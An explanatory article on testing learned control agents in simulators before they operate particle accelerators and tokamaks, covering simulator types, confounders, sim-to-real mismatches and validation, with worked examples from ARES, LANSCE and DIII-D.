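# Testing learned agents in simulators before they operate scientific instruments, and the gap between simulated and real behaviour

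## Learned agents, scientific instruments and their simulators

Someone must choose the settings of a large scientific instrument and keep adjusting them as the machine warms up, wears and drifts. In most control rooms, a human operator still does this. A growing number of research groups now give part of the job to a learned agent, a program that reads measurements from the instrument and chooses its next settings using a rule learned from data or trial and error, rather than one written by an engineer. Because time on the instrument is scarce and a bad setting can damage it, developers usually test the agent first on a simulator, a program that takes the agent's actions and returns computed measurements. Some agents that do well in the simulator fail on the real instrument. Engineers call the difference between an agent's behaviour or performance in the simulator and on the real instrument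 the sim-to-real gap.

### Accelerators and tokamaks

A particle accelerator uses electric fields to bring charged particles to high energy and magnets to steer and focus them into a beam. In a linear accelerator, or linac, the particles pass once through a line of metal cavities whose oscillating fields push them forward. In a storage ring, magnets bend them round a closed path many times. Physicists collide the beams, hospitals treat tumours with them, and "light sources" circulate electrons to produce X-rays. A modern machine has hundreds to thousands of separately controlled elements, according to *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (Anzalone, 2026). Operators cannot set these elements independently, because a change to one magnet alters the beam that every later element receives. Temperature and ground motion also cause drift, a slow change in the machine's behaviour at unchanged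 settings. A stray beam can damage vacuum components, make surrounding material radioactive, or warm a superconducting magnet until it stops superconducting. Even when nothing is damaged, losing the beam at the Advanced Light Source in Berkeley typically delays dozens of experiments by at least 30 minutes, according to *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025).

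A tokamak is a machine for research into nuclear fusion. Its ring-shaped vacuum chamber holds a plasma, a gas of hydrogen isotopes so hot that the electrons have separated from the nuclei. Magnetic fields keep the plasma away from the wall, which it must not touch because it is at over 100 million degrees. One set of coils makes a field that runs the long way round the ring, and a large electric current through the plasma adds a field that circles the short way. The particles follow the resulting spiral field lines. Further coils control the plasma's position and shape. Designers favour a plasma that is taller than it is wide because it confines heat better, but a tall plasma is unstable and, without correction, slides up or down into the wall, often within milliseconds. A controller therefore reads magnetic sensors around the chamber and adjusts the coil voltages, typically thousands of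 times a second, whereas someone tuning an accelerator can often pause to think between settings. If the controller fails, the plasma may disrupt, losing its heat and current almost at once and putting large thermal and mechanical loads on the vessel.

### A task with five magnets

ARES, a research linac at the DESY laboratory in Hamburg, has a short section where five magnets steer and focus an electron beam onto a screen. Kaiser, Xu and colleagues (2024) chose this task as a benchmark in *Reinforcement learning-trained optimisers and Bayesian optimisation for online particle accelerator tuning* because operators of linear accelerators everywhere do some version of it at start-up. One magnet steers the beam vertically and another steers it horizontally. The other three are quadrupoles, which squeeze the beam in one plane while spreading it in the other, so producing a small round spot requires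 several quadrupoles with opposing effects. A quadrupole also deflects any beam passing through it off-centre, so operators cannot settle the focusing first and the steering afterwards.

The screen lights up where the electrons strike it. A camera photographs the spot, and software fits a bell-shaped distribution to the image and returns four numbers: the horizontal and vertical position, μx and μy, and the horizontal and vertical size, σx and σy. A human operator types in four target values, and the agent has to find five magnet settings that produce them.

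This task illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. The *observation* is what the agent receives at each step, here thirteen numbers: the four measured beam parameters, the five current magnet settings and the four target values. The *action* is what the agent sends back, here five changes to the magnet settings, each limited to a tenth of that magnet's range. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. At ARES it is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 nodes. An *episode* is one run of this loop of observation and action, from a fixed starting setting to the end of the attempt.

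To score an attempt, Kaiser and colleagues average the four errors:

D = ¼ ( |μx − μx′| + |σx − σx′| + |μy − μy′| + |σy − σy′| )

where the primes mark the targets. Suppose the operator wants a spot 0.2 mm wide and high at the centre of the screen, and the beam lands 1.0 mm to the right and 0.6 mm low, with sizes of 0.5 and 0.3 mm. The errors are 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 mm, and D is 0.5 mm.

The *reward* is a number that the training algorithm uses to judge how good a step was. *Learning to Do or Learning While Doing*, a preprint of the study by Kaiser, Eichler and colleagues (2023), gives the formula. Leaving aside the weights on the four errors, the reward is ln D before the action minus ln D after it, and the algorithm doubles the result whenever it is negative. Because of the logarithm, halving the error gives the same reward of 0.69 whether the beam is 1 mm off or 0.05 mm off, so the policy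 is still rewarded for late refinements. The doubling means that a step that spoils the beam and a second step that repairs it add up to a negative reward, so a policy gains nothing by swinging back and forth. Training aims to maximise the *return*, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … over an episode, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A step with a poor reward can therefore be worth taking if it leads to better ones.

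The thirteen numbers don't include the slight misalignments of the quadrupoles and the screen, which nobody knows exactly, or the position, angle and shape of the incoming beam, which vary from day to day. Both affect where the beam lands. Together they make up the *hidden state*, the conditions that affect the outcome but that the agent cannot observe. The agent can therefore need to act differently on different days even when the thirteen numbers are the same.

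Hidden state is also the clearest difference between testing in the simulator and testing on the machine, because the developer sets it in the simulator. Each of the study's 300 simulated trials specifies a target beam, a set of misalignments and an incoming beam in advance, and can be repeated at will. On the real accelerator, the team could neither measure nor control the misalignments or the incoming beam.

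### Three kinds of agent

The agents that now operate instruments differ mainly in where they learn. A policy trained by reinforcement learning does all its learning beforehand. The ARES policy trained for six million steps in a simulator. The team then ran it on the real accelerator with no further training (zero-shot transfer), and it tuned the beam faster than a Bayesian optimiser. The policy is fixed by then, so choosing each setting takes only one pass through a small network, which needs about a thousandth of the Bayesian optimiser's computing time.

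A Bayesian optimiser, in its basic form, starts with no information about the machine. It tries a few settings (five random ones at ARES) and fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted result and an uncertainty for every untried setting. An acquisition function then scores the candidates, favouring settings with a high predicted result or high uncertainty. The optimiser tries the highest-scoring setting, refits the model and repeats. Santamaria Garcia (2026), an accelerator physicist at the University of Liverpool, contrasts this method with reinforcement learning in the lecture *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning II*. Bayesian optimisation reduces experience to pairs of setting and outcome, as though the machine were a fixed map from one to the other, whereas reinforcement learning keeps the transitions, including how each action changed the situation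 in which the next one was taken.

When developers test a trained policy in a simulator, they are testing the same policy that later runs the machine. With a Bayesian optimiser, they carry over only the procedure, such as the choice of acquisition function and the limits on step size, and fit a new model to real data.

In practice, the agent and the simulator are not always separate. In *Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization and Extremum Seeking for Drift-Tube Linac Tuning at LANSCE*, Leon, Rivera Orona and colleagues (2026) give their optimiser for the Los Alamos linac prior information from simulation. The optimiser tries to maximise the share of particles that survive to the end of the linac, modelled as g(x) = f(x) + δ(x). Here x stands for eight radio-frequency settings, f is a model fitted in advance to simulated data and then frozen, and δ is a correction that the optimiser learns from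 measurements during tuning. The simulator is in effect part of the agent, and a wrong f can mislead the search until there are enough measurements for δ to offset the error.

The third kind of agent is a language model that calls instrument software. It learned from text, mostly long before anyone connected it to the instrument. At the Advanced Light Source, a user of Hellert and colleagues' system asked in one paragraph for a measurement of how the beam size responds to the gaps of certain magnets. The system looked up three days of archived gap values, found the right control channels, wrote a script that swept each gap through 30 points and back, and plotted the result. A human operator had to approve anything that would change a setting. Du, Yin and colleagues run such agents at the Advanced Photon Source near Chicago. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific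 User Facilities* (2026), they recommend giving the model a few high-level tools, such as one that acquires an image at a stated location, and leaving motors, shutters and safety limits to conventional code underneath.

A language model can also propose the settings directly. *Large language models for human-machine collaborative particle accelerator tuning through natural language* (Kaiser, Lauscher and Eichler, 2025) tested 14 models on the five-magnet task, in simulation only, and the best of them fell well short of the trained policy. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result is little evidence of how current models would perform. The range of possible actions matters more for testing. The ARES policy can output only five bounded numbers, whereas an action of the Advanced Light Source system may be a newly written program.

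### Four kinds of simulator

Fidelity is how closely a simulator reproduces the instrument's behaviour in the respects that matter for a stated use. Higher fidelity usually takes more computing time, and the common kinds of simulator balance the two differently.

*Physics code* calculates the motion of the beam or plasma from the equations that govern it. Leon and colleagues use a code called HPSim, which tracks 1,048,576 simulated particles through a model of the Los Alamos linac, but they considered it too slow to run during operation. Anzalone notes that a full accelerator simulation may take seconds per step. At one second per step, the six million steps used to train the ARES policy would have taken 69 days of continuous running, and developers usually train a policy more than once.

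A *fast approximation* can be made by simplifying the physics, or by running the slow code a limited number of times and fitting a model to the results. Cheetah, the program in which Kaiser and colleagues trained their policy, is fast because it computes only linear beam dynamics. The f in the Los Alamos optimiser is a fit to 2,000 HPSim runs, all within 3 per cent in amplitude and 3 degrees in phase of the nominal settings. The fit has no data outside that range, and within it the fit reproduces HPSim's errors and adds some of its own.

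A *model learned from past runs* is fitted to the instrument's own records rather than built from equations. *Reinforcement Learning in Particle Accelerators* (Santamaria Garcia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a neural network trained on real accelerator data to imitate the magnet power supplies at Fermilab. Such a model can pick up quirks that no one thought to put into a physics code. Its weakness is that operators avoid bad settings, so the records contain the least data on settings that an untested agent might try.

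*Replay* feeds recorded measurements back to the agent, so every value is real, including the noise. But once the agent picks a magnet setting that differs from the recorded one, there is no measurement to return. Replay is therefore a full test only where the agent's choices don't affect the data that follow. One example is a filter that decides which particle collisions to store, since the collisions happen either way. Anzalone's survey mentions policies evaluated on recorded collision data. For the five-magnet task, replay can check little more than whether the agent reads its inputs correctly and proposes a sensible first move.

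People in the field also use the term *digital twin*, though loosely. *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026) reports that the SLAC laboratory in California wants a twin that gives operators insight into the machine's behaviour, supplies a starting point for tuning and helps plan experiments before beam time. In *RL in Particle Accelerators*, a talk at SLAC on 17 July 2026, Santamaria Garcia (2026) also listed continuous calibration against experimental data, replay of past beam-time runs in simulation and measurement of the sim-to-real gap. In this usage, a digital twin differs from an ordinary simulator by having a standing connection to one particular machine. A twin of ARES should therefore describe the machine in its current state, whereas an ordinary simulator may describe it as designed. Any of the first three kinds of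 simulator could serve as the core of a twin. The connection does not guarantee that the model is accurate, and the hidden state must still be inferred from measurements.

### Training, validation and deployment

The same talk divides the life of a simulator-trained policy into three stages and gives an order of magnitude for each.

| Stage | Where it happens | Does the policy change? | Typical amount | What comes out |
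| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Simulator | Yes | 10⁵ to 10⁸ control steps | A candidate policy |
| Validation | Simulator, from new starting conditions | No | 10² to 10³ episodes | A decision on whether to try the real machine |
| Deployment | Real accelerator | No | At most about 10³ control steps per day of beam time | A policy acting on the beam |

These are rules of thumb. In the March lecture, Santamaria Garcia put training at 10³ to 10⁶ interactions, a range that the ARES policy exceeds. The daily figure for the real machine is given alongside a control rate of 1 to 10 steps per second. At one step per second, a thousand steps would take 17 minutes, so the control rate alone cannot explain the daily figure. Waiting for magnets to settle, checking that they reached the requested value and sharing the day with other work presumably take up much of the remaining time. The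 mismatch between the stages remains after any reasonable correction to these figures. At a thousand steps a day, six million training steps would occupy the accelerator for more than 16 years. A few groups train on the machine itself, but on tasks with few settings and an informative reward at every step. Santamaria Garcia, Xu and colleagues report that about 350 interactions were enough at CERN's AWAKE experiment.

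Validation uses a *frozen* policy, one whose network no longer changes. If the policy kept learning during the test, the score would describe a policy that no longer existed by the end, and the test conditions would have become training material. When the policy is frozen and the starting conditions are new, the average score is what the July slides call an unbiased estimate of performance. This estimate applies only to the conditions that the simulator generates, and the slides also warn that passing this stage does not guarantee success on the machine. A Bayesian optimiser learns afresh in every episode, so the developer can freeze only its procedure. For a language-model agent, freezing means keeping the model version, the instructions and the tools fixed.

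Kaiser and colleagues wrote one software environment that defines the observations, actions and rewards, and that can run on either the simulator Cheetah or the accelerator's control system. The agent's code stays the same in both cases, but the accelerator adds steps between an action and the next observation. In the simulator, an action takes effect as soon as the agent issues it. On the accelerator, software first converts the requested focusing strength into a current, using a value for the beam energy that may be out of date, and checks the current against hardware limits. The power supply then has to deliver the current, the magnet has to settle, and the camera image has to be processed before the agent can receive its next observation. An interlock, a protection system independent of the agent that stops the machine when a limit is crossed, can interrupt this sequence at any point.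 Santamaria Garcia's slides note that a correct policy can fail if this sequence differs from the one assumed in training.

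## Why the simulator comes first, and what noise and confounders it removes

### The case for the simulator, and the objections

Developers give four reasons for testing an agent in a simulator first: instrument time is scarce, exploration can do damage, a simulator can repeat identical conditions, and it exposes the hidden state. All four are sound for a policy that needs millions of training steps on a slow machine, but some are weak for other agents and machines.

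Scarce machine time matters more when each step is slow and the agent needs many steps. *Bayesian Optimization of The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider Luminosity via s* Control* (Gu, Coe and colleagues, 2026) first tests its Bayesian optimiser on the ion source that feeds the collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. After changing a setting, the team waited up to 14 seconds for the power supplies to stabilise and then took four measurements 8 seconds apart, so each step took about 46 seconds. Nobody could train the ARES policy at that pace. The Bayesian optimiser, however, tuned ten settings in 70 steps and another nine in 60, without a simulator or earlier data. The beam intensity rose by about 70 per cent. Each stage of the tuning took a few hours, whereas an experienced operator needs one to two weeks to match the result by hand.

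Some machines produce data so fast that even reinforcement learning can do without a simulator. Scomparin, Caselle and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to damp sideways oscillations of the beam at the KARA storage ring in Karlsruhe (*Microsecond-Latency Feedback at a Particle Accelerator by Online Reinforcement Learning on Hardware*). The beam passes the position monitor about 2.7 million times a second, so an episode of 2,048 steps lasts less than a millisecond. They trained the policy from scratch on the real ring, and it performed about as well as the commercial feedback system installed there. A simulator would have saved almost no machine time and added its own errors.

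The risk of damage is harder to dismiss, because a single bad step can cause it. *Implementation and Deployment of an Injection Tuning Tool Using Bayesian Optimization* (2025) warns that at the SuperKEKB collider in Japan, an optimiser free to search a wide range may increase stray radiation from injection and trigger beam aborts.

Teams that let the agent explore on the real machine restrict it instead. The SuperKEKB tool has to keep stray radiation below a threshold. Scomparin and colleagues chose 2,048 steps because an untrained agent could not lose the beam in that time. On the LANSCE linac at Los Alamos, Leon and colleagues limited each step to 0.05 degrees of phase and 0.02 per cent of amplitude, well below what they had allowed in simulation.

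Before that, they had used the simulator to find out which methods were risky. Extremum seeking, one of the candidates, oscillates each setting at its own frequency and gradually moves towards better results. In simulation it eventually performed as well as any method they tried, but in its early steps the share of particles surviving to the end of the linac fell. When conditions oscillated slowly, 69.8 per cent of particles survived in the bottom 1 per cent of its results, against 75.1 per cent for a hybrid that began with step-limited Bayesian optimisation and later switched to extremum seeking. On the real linac, the lost particles would have struck the machine, so the team took the hybrid to the accelerator.

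A simulator and a learner on the machine can also divide the work. *Operational Accelerator Tuning via Model-Coupled Optics and Bayesian Steering* (Hassan, Shelbaya and colleagues, 2026) describes a method used at the TRIUMF laboratory in Vancouver, in which a digital twin set the focusing magnets and a Bayesian optimiser handled only the steering, working on the live beam within hardware limits and interlocks. This took between a sixth and a quarter as many steps as having the optimiser do both jobs. The method suits machines where physicists can calculate the focusing well but cannot calculate the small misalignments.

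Exposing the hidden state lets the developer work out the right answer and compare the agent's answer with it. Leon and colleagues tested three Bayesian optimisers and an older method, Nelder–Mead, which moves a small cluster of trial settings towards better readings. To imitate a real monitor, they added random errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points to every simulated particle count. Nelder–Mead looked best on these noisy counts, but it had been following the random errors. When the team switched off the added noise and re-evaluated the settings each method had found, Nelder–Mead fell to third, with 82.05 per cent of particles surviving, against 82.96 and 82.33 per cent for the two Bayesian optimisers with restrained steps.

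Any method that relies on its best reading will settle on one that is high by chance. If 75 settings were all equally good, and each reading had an independent error of 2 points, the highest reading would be nearly 5 points above the true value on average. The team could not have switched off the noise on the real linac, so Nelder–Mead might have kept its first place.

The most serious objection is that some tasks have no adequate physics simulator. Rajput, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators*, give the example of losses from the beam halo, the thin cloud of particles around the main beam. Operators reduce these losses by trial and error because they lack a suitable model. Tokamak plasma rotation also lacks an adequate simulator. In such cases, developers usually fit a model to the instrument's past records and test the agent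 in that model. This still saves machine time and can repeat conditions. But the fitted model doesn't reveal the instrument's hidden state, because the records never contained it, and it predicts damage poorly because the records include little data on bad settings.

### Why the same settings give different results

Suppose an operator at ARES sends the same five magnet settings twice and gets two different beam sizes. This can have several causes, and a fix for one may not work for another.

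*Measurement noise* is error in the reading while the beam itself stays the same. At the Brookhaven ion source, the intensity signal had a standard deviation of 10 per cent. If the errors are independent, averaging four readings halves the scatter.

*Shot-to-shot variation* is a real change in the beam from one pulse to the next, or in the plasma from one discharge to the next. Two good monitors measuring the same pulse would show the same change, whereas measurement noise would differ between them. Averaging over pulses gives the typical result, but it does not help someone who needs one particular pulse, or one tokamak discharge, to go well. The LANSCE simulator reproduces a little of this variation because it draws a fresh sample of particles for each run, which alone changes the result by 0.1 to 0.5 per cent.

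*Drift* persists from one reading to the next, so taking more readings at about the same time doesn't average it out. *Improved Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control of Time-Varying Systems* (2025) lists some causes in large accelerators, including temperature, which changes the amplitude and phase of the accelerating fields, and changes in components from use and maintenance. Drift isn't always steady. At the Brookhaven ion source, the signal fell during one tuning run and rose during the next, so subtracting a fixed trend would not have corrected both.

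*Hysteresis* means that a machine's behaviour depends on how it reached its current settings. The iron core of an electromagnet keeps some magnetisation when the current falls, so a magnet brought down to a given current produces a slightly different field from one brought up to it. Drift happens even if nobody touches the machine, whereas the agent's own moves cause hysteresis, and large reversals cause more of it. At ARES, Kaiser and colleagues had the Bayesian optimiser return to its best setting at the end of each trial. The beam error after the return differed from the error first measured at that setting by a median of 11 µm and a maximum of 42 µm. Noise and drift contributed to these differences, as well as hysteresis.

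*Delay* is the time between a change of setting and its full effect, or between the effect and the reading. Waiting solves the problem but uses machine time. Leon and colleagues, for example, paused for three seconds after every step. Sometimes the wait is too long to be practical. At the Brookhaven collider, the detector signal that Gu and colleagues most wanted to improve arrived several minutes late, so they had to optimise a different one.

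Any of these disturbances becomes a *confounder* if it falls mostly on one agent's runs, because the experimenter will mistake its effect for a difference between the agents. Drift that affects both agents equally makes both look worse but leaves the comparison intact. Hysteresis can be a confounder if an agent that makes large, abrupt moves always runs first and leaves the magnets in a poor state for the other.

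### A confounded comparison

Take two agents that focus a beam. On a stable machine, agent A leaves an error of 20 µm and agent B an error of 25 µm, so A is truly 5 µm better. The team tests B on Monday, when the machine is stable, and A on Tuesday, when drift adds 12 µm to every error. A scores 32 µm and B scores 25 µm, and B looks 7 µm better:

measured difference (A − B) = true difference + difference in drift = −5 + 12 = +7 µm

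Repeating the runs does not help. A hundred runs on each day would give a very precise estimate of the wrong number.

| Test | A's error (µm) | B's error (µm) | Apparent winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B on the stable day, A on the drifting day | 32 | 25 | B, by 7 |
| Simulator, no drift | 20 | 25 | A, by 5 |
| Simulator, the same drift for both | 32 | 37 | A, by 5 |
| Real machine, random order, drift in half of all runs | 26 on average | 31 on average | A, by 5 on average |

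In the simulator the developer gives both agents the same conditions, so the drift term is zero whether or not the simulation includes drift. (This assumes that drift costs both agents the same. If A copes with it better than B, the gap depends on how much drift there is, and the developer should run the comparison at several levels.)

On the real machine, the team can't hold drift constant, but it can avoid systematically favouring either agent by tossing a coin to decide which one runs next. The average in the last row is correct, but no comparison based on one day per agent matches it. Half the time, A gets the bad day and B looks 7 µm better. The other half, B gets the bad day and A looks 17 µm better. If each run has an independent 50% chance of encountering the drift, ten runs per agent reduce the standard error of the difference to about 2.7 µm, which is barely enough to detect a true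 advantage of 5 µm. If conditions change only from one day to the next, the twenty runs take twenty days.

Pairing the agents' runs takes less machine time. The team runs both agents back to back, so that the machine drifts little between runs, and resets the magnets in between to limit hysteresis. The team also chooses at random which agent goes first, because if A always ran before B on a steadily worsening machine, B would face worse conditions.

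When Gu and colleagues moved from the ion source to the collider, they wanted to raise the collision rate by moving the points where one of the beams is narrowest. The collision rate falls for hours after each filling, as the beams lose particles and spread out. This decay is a confounder, because a setting tried late looks worse than the same setting tried early. To correct for this, they returned to the default setting at the beginning, middle and end of the experiment, and every 60 seconds during its second tuning cycle. They then fitted a decay curve to those baseline readings and judged the other settings by their distance from the curve.

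The best of 15 settings was 0.036 kHz above this baseline curve, which is less than the noise level of 0.078 kHz. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence of a gain over the default. This is partly because the substitute signal counted collisions along the whole length of the long particle bunches, so moving the narrowest point changed it very little.

### What a clean test leaves out

Testing agents under identical conditions lets a developer attribute a difference in results to the agents, but it doesn't show that the difference would persist on a real machine, where many other things vary. Statisticians call the first property internal validity and the second external validity. Removing disturbances from a test usually increases internal validity and reduces external validity. Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, note that simulated data tend to be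 clean and well structured, without the noise, variability and rare events of real operation. They add that artificial noise rarely captures the full complexity of a working environment. A developer can add only the disturbances that someone has thought of and can describe.

The LANSCE team tried to get some of both by making the simulation harder in stages. In the first stage, the linac was wrongly modelled but stable. In the second, the team made all 88 settings of the downstream section drift, each at its own rate or frequency. One Bayesian optimiser discouraged large steps by marking down distant settings, and another banned steps above a fixed size. The first found better settings on the stable linac, but the second did better under both steady and oscillating drift. Under oscillating drift, the second averaged 80.7 per cent survival and the first 79.7. The team had also modified both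 optimisers for the second stage, to shrink their steps over time and give less weight to old data, so drift may not be the whole explanation for the change in ranking.

On the accelerator, the hybrid method cut beam losses by about 25 per cent. The team tried several variants with different amounts of simulated and historical data, but had beam time for only one run of each. Those runs aren't enough to rank the variants, since any difference between two runs may come from the state of the linac at the time.

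### Six ways in which the machine can depart from the simulator

In the July talk, Santamaria Garcia sorted the ways a well-trained policy can fail on a real accelerator into six mismatches.

- An *observation mismatch* means that the agent's inputs are not what they were in training. At ARES, if the beam misses the screen, the fitting software still returns four numbers, and they are false. In simulation the policy had always received the correct ones. The risk is present even when the inputs have the same definition in both places: in *Reinforcement Learning applied to Optimization of LHC beams* (2026), a study at CERN, they came from pre-computed samples in training and from measured beam profiles in operation.
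- An *action mismatch* means that the machine does something other than what the agent requested. Suppose the conversion software assumes a beam energy of 100 MeV when the true energy is 105 MeV. Every quadrupole then focuses about 5 per cent more weakly than the policy asked.
- An *uncertainty mismatch* means that noise or unfamiliar conditions exceed what the agent met in training. An optimiser developed with the 2 per cent noise of the LANSCE simulations would meet readings five times as scattered at the Brookhaven ion source. One that trusts its best reading too much may do well in the first setting and get stuck in the second, as some versions of the Kaiser and colleagues optimiser did on leaving the simulator.
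- A *closed-loop mismatch* is a fault of timing. Some power supplies at the ion source need 14 seconds to settle. A script that took its reading after 7 seconds would judge the new setting by a beam that still partly reflected the old one.
- A *safety mismatch* occurs when a protection system steps in. If an interlock blocks a change and the agent's software records the change as made, the agent attributes the next reading to a setting that the machine never had.
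- A *hidden-transition mismatch* means that the machine itself responds differently from the model. Anzalone describes agents that could set up the electron line of CERN's AWAKE experiment in a handful of steps. Weeks or months after training, they needed more steps or failed altogether, because the relation between settings and beam had drifted.

The categories overlap, so they are more useful as a checklist than as a classification. A slow magnet, for example, could count as a closed-loop mismatch because the reading comes too early, or as a hidden-transition mismatch because the magnet is slower than the model assumed. Mismatches also differ in how hard they are to repair. A wrong beam energy or an early reading is an ordinary software fault, which an engineer can find by sending one known change through the system and comparing the requested, applied and measured values. A machine that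 has changed since the data were taken is a harder problem. Santamaria Garcia suggests fine-tuning the policy on the machine or including such effects in training.

### Controlling plasma rotation at DIII-D

A tokamak experiment shows several of these mismatches. The plasma in a tokamak flows round the ring, generally faster at the centre than at the edge. The speed at each distance from the centre, called the rotation profile, affects how stable the plasma is and how well it holds its heat. Existing controllers regulate only the average speed. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026) aimed to control the whole profile at DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego.

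Their policy acts every 20 milliseconds and has four controls. Two are the power and torque of the neutral beams, streams of fast atoms that heat the plasma and make it rotate. The third is a valve that puffs in gas, which slows the rotation from the edge inwards because the new particles are nearly at rest. The last is microwave heating of the electrons, which tends to lower the density and so speed up the rotation.

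The team trained neural networks to predict the plasma's next state from its present state and the control settings, using about 18,000 past DIII-D discharges of about four seconds each. They used these networks instead of a physics simulator, citing earlier work which suggests that purely physics-based models may not lead to accurate control. They trained 25 networks, each on a different resampling of the records. During policy training, each simulated discharge used one of the 25, so the policy had to cope with the different plasma behaviours that the records made plausible. For testing, the team averaged the predictions of all 25, which matched held-out data best.

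In this simulated test, the policy had a root-mean-square error of 29.5 across the profile. The best of the twelve other learning methods scored 32.1, and a policy that imitated past control actions scored 36.5. The same 25 networks were used for training and testing, so the test was not independent. If the networks share an error about how the plasma responds, a policy can exploit it in training without being penalized in the test.

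The policy also received different plasma profiles in the simulator than on the tokamak. The simulator used Zipfit profiles. These are smooth and obey physical constraints, but software can only reconstruct them after a discharge is over. On the tokamak, the policy had to use noisy, quickly fluctuating real-time estimates from a neural network called RTCAKENN. The team tried to build the simulator from RTCAKENN data instead, but its networks did not learn well from such a noisy signal. As a precaution, the team added random noise to the policy's inputs during training, raising the level until performance began to suffer. Because this noise had a mean of zero, it would not have prepared the policy for any consistent difference between the real-time estimates and the Zipfit profiles.

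The learned model also had no actuator delay or lag, so the effect of a control action appeared clearly and immediately.

The paper reports one real discharge under the policy's control, number 203022. The policy took over at 1.5 seconds and quickly adjusted the torque to bring the rotation towards the first target. When the target dropped at 3 seconds, the policy opened the gas valve sharply and reduced the torque slightly, and the rotation fell. At 4.5 seconds the target moved again, to a profile close to the existing one. The rotation near the centre then jumped, for reasons the team could not establish, and at about 5.2 seconds it returned towards the target without help from the controller. An offset between the rotation and its target persisted throughout.

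The team then simulated the same pattern of targets, from high rotation to low and back, 30 times with different random seeds. The simulated plasma tracked the targets well. The policy moved the controls in broadly the same directions as in the real discharge but by very different amounts. Sonker and colleagues attribute these differences mainly to the change from Zipfit to RTCAKENN signals.

That is plausible, but the comparison between simulator and tokamak is confounded. The signals and actuator lag changed, and the microwave sources and neutral beams had problems during the session. The records behind the simulator also span more than a decade of upgrades, so the networks had learned from several slightly different machines. One discharge cannot show how much each factor contributed to the offset. It does show that the policy could run on the real control system and respond to a changed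 target in a physically sensible way, but it is weak evidence of how reliably the policy would do so or how large the offset would usually be.

### Imitating the real-time signals in training

Changing only the signals in the simulator shows how much damage they do. A follow-up study, *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control* (Sonker, Hu and colleagues, 2026), makes this possible with an observation converter, a neural network that takes a smooth offline profile and produces what the real-time system might have reported for the same plasma. It learned from about 5,000 discharges for which both versions of the profile exist. It outputs a mean and a spread, from which the simulator draws a random value.

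The converter changes only what the policy receives. At each step, the simulator computes the next smooth profile as before and calculates the reward from it. The converter then makes a noisy version of the profile, which the policy uses to choose its action. The simulated plasma therefore responds to each action exactly as it would without the converter, but the policy has to control it using realistic measurements.

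The team tested policies for rotation and for electron temperature on 43 discharges with 30 repeats each. They used two simulators, the original type of recurrent network and a separately built transformer, to check that the policies were not exploiting the quirks of one model. The scores are returns, and values closer to zero are better.

| Profile and simulator | Smooth signals | Imitated real-time signals, trained without converter | Imitated real-time signals, trained with converter |
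| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotation, recurrent | −298.5 | −1032.1 | −405.1 |
| Rotation, transformer | −344.6 | −1544.4 | −482.4 |
| Temperature, recurrent | −148.6 | −353.4 | −246.9 |
| Temperature, transformer | −249.9 | −603.5 | −357.0 |

In the recurrent simulator, changing the signal but not the plasma model made the return for rotation more than three times as bad. Training with the converter recovered about 85 per cent of the loss for rotation but only about half for temperature. This supports the team's earlier explanation better than discharge 203022 could, because only the signal differed between the first two columns.

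The test favours the converter because the same network produced the noisy signals for both training and testing, so it matters how closely those signals resemble the real ones. On held-out discharges, the converter explained about 66 per cent of the variation in the real-time estimates, and its 95 per cent intervals contained about 96 per cent of them. The team also replayed recorded discharges and compared the policy's actions on converted signals with its actions on the real recorded ones. The correlation was 0.97, and for rotation, the action on the real signal fell within the range produced by the converter 83 per cent of the time. A replay cannot show whether small differences in action would build up over a discharge.

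Two real discharges followed, one for each profile. For rotation, the root-mean-square error was 27.4 km/s against an average target of 139.5 km/s, and the plasma rotated 10.1 km/s too fast on average. For electron temperature, the root-mean-square error was 0.72 keV against an average target of 1.40 keV, and the plasma was 0.56 keV (40 per cent) too hot on average. The temperature test was harder because the temperature was already climbing steeply when the policy took over. If the errors and averages cover the same data points, the constant offset accounts for about a seventh of the squared error in rotation and about three fifths in temperature.

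Comparing these figures with the earlier rotation discharge can't isolate the converter's benefit, because the targets were different and the new policy also had different beam controls, a running total of past errors to discourage lasting offsets, and a summary of the plasma's recent behaviour. A direct test would run two otherwise identical policies, one trained with the converter and one without, in random order in the same session. Sonker and colleagues report real discharges only for the policy trained with the converter, citing operational limits, and call the two discharges demonstrations. The training also didn't include actuator or sensor failures.

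## When a simulator is accurate enough to judge an agent

The rotation policy at DIII-D showed that a large set of real records does not guarantee that a simulator is accurate enough to judge an agent. That also depends on how the developers compared the simulator with the machine and what they want to conclude from the test.

### Verification, calibration and validation

*Verification* establishes, without using the instrument, that the program correctly solves the equations its developers chose. For example, in an accelerator code, an electron that enters a two-metre stretch without magnets at an angle of one milliradian should leave it two millimetres further off-axis, which a programmer can check by hand. *Calibration* adjusts uncertain parameters, such as the beam energy or a magnet's misalignment, until the output fits measurements. *Validation* compares the simulator's predictions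 with measurements not used in the fitting.

Developers can easily turn validation into calibration by accident. If a developer sees that the simulator matches Tuesday's data poorly, changes a parameter and reports the better match, those data have become calibration data, and they need to test the simulator again on new data.

Validation shows only that a simulator is accurate enough for a stated purpose. That purpose determines which quantities must be accurate, over what range of conditions, and how much error is tolerable. For example, an accelerator simulator that underestimated every beam size by 10 µm could still rank two tuning agents correctly, but it couldn't show that either would meet a 50 µm specification.

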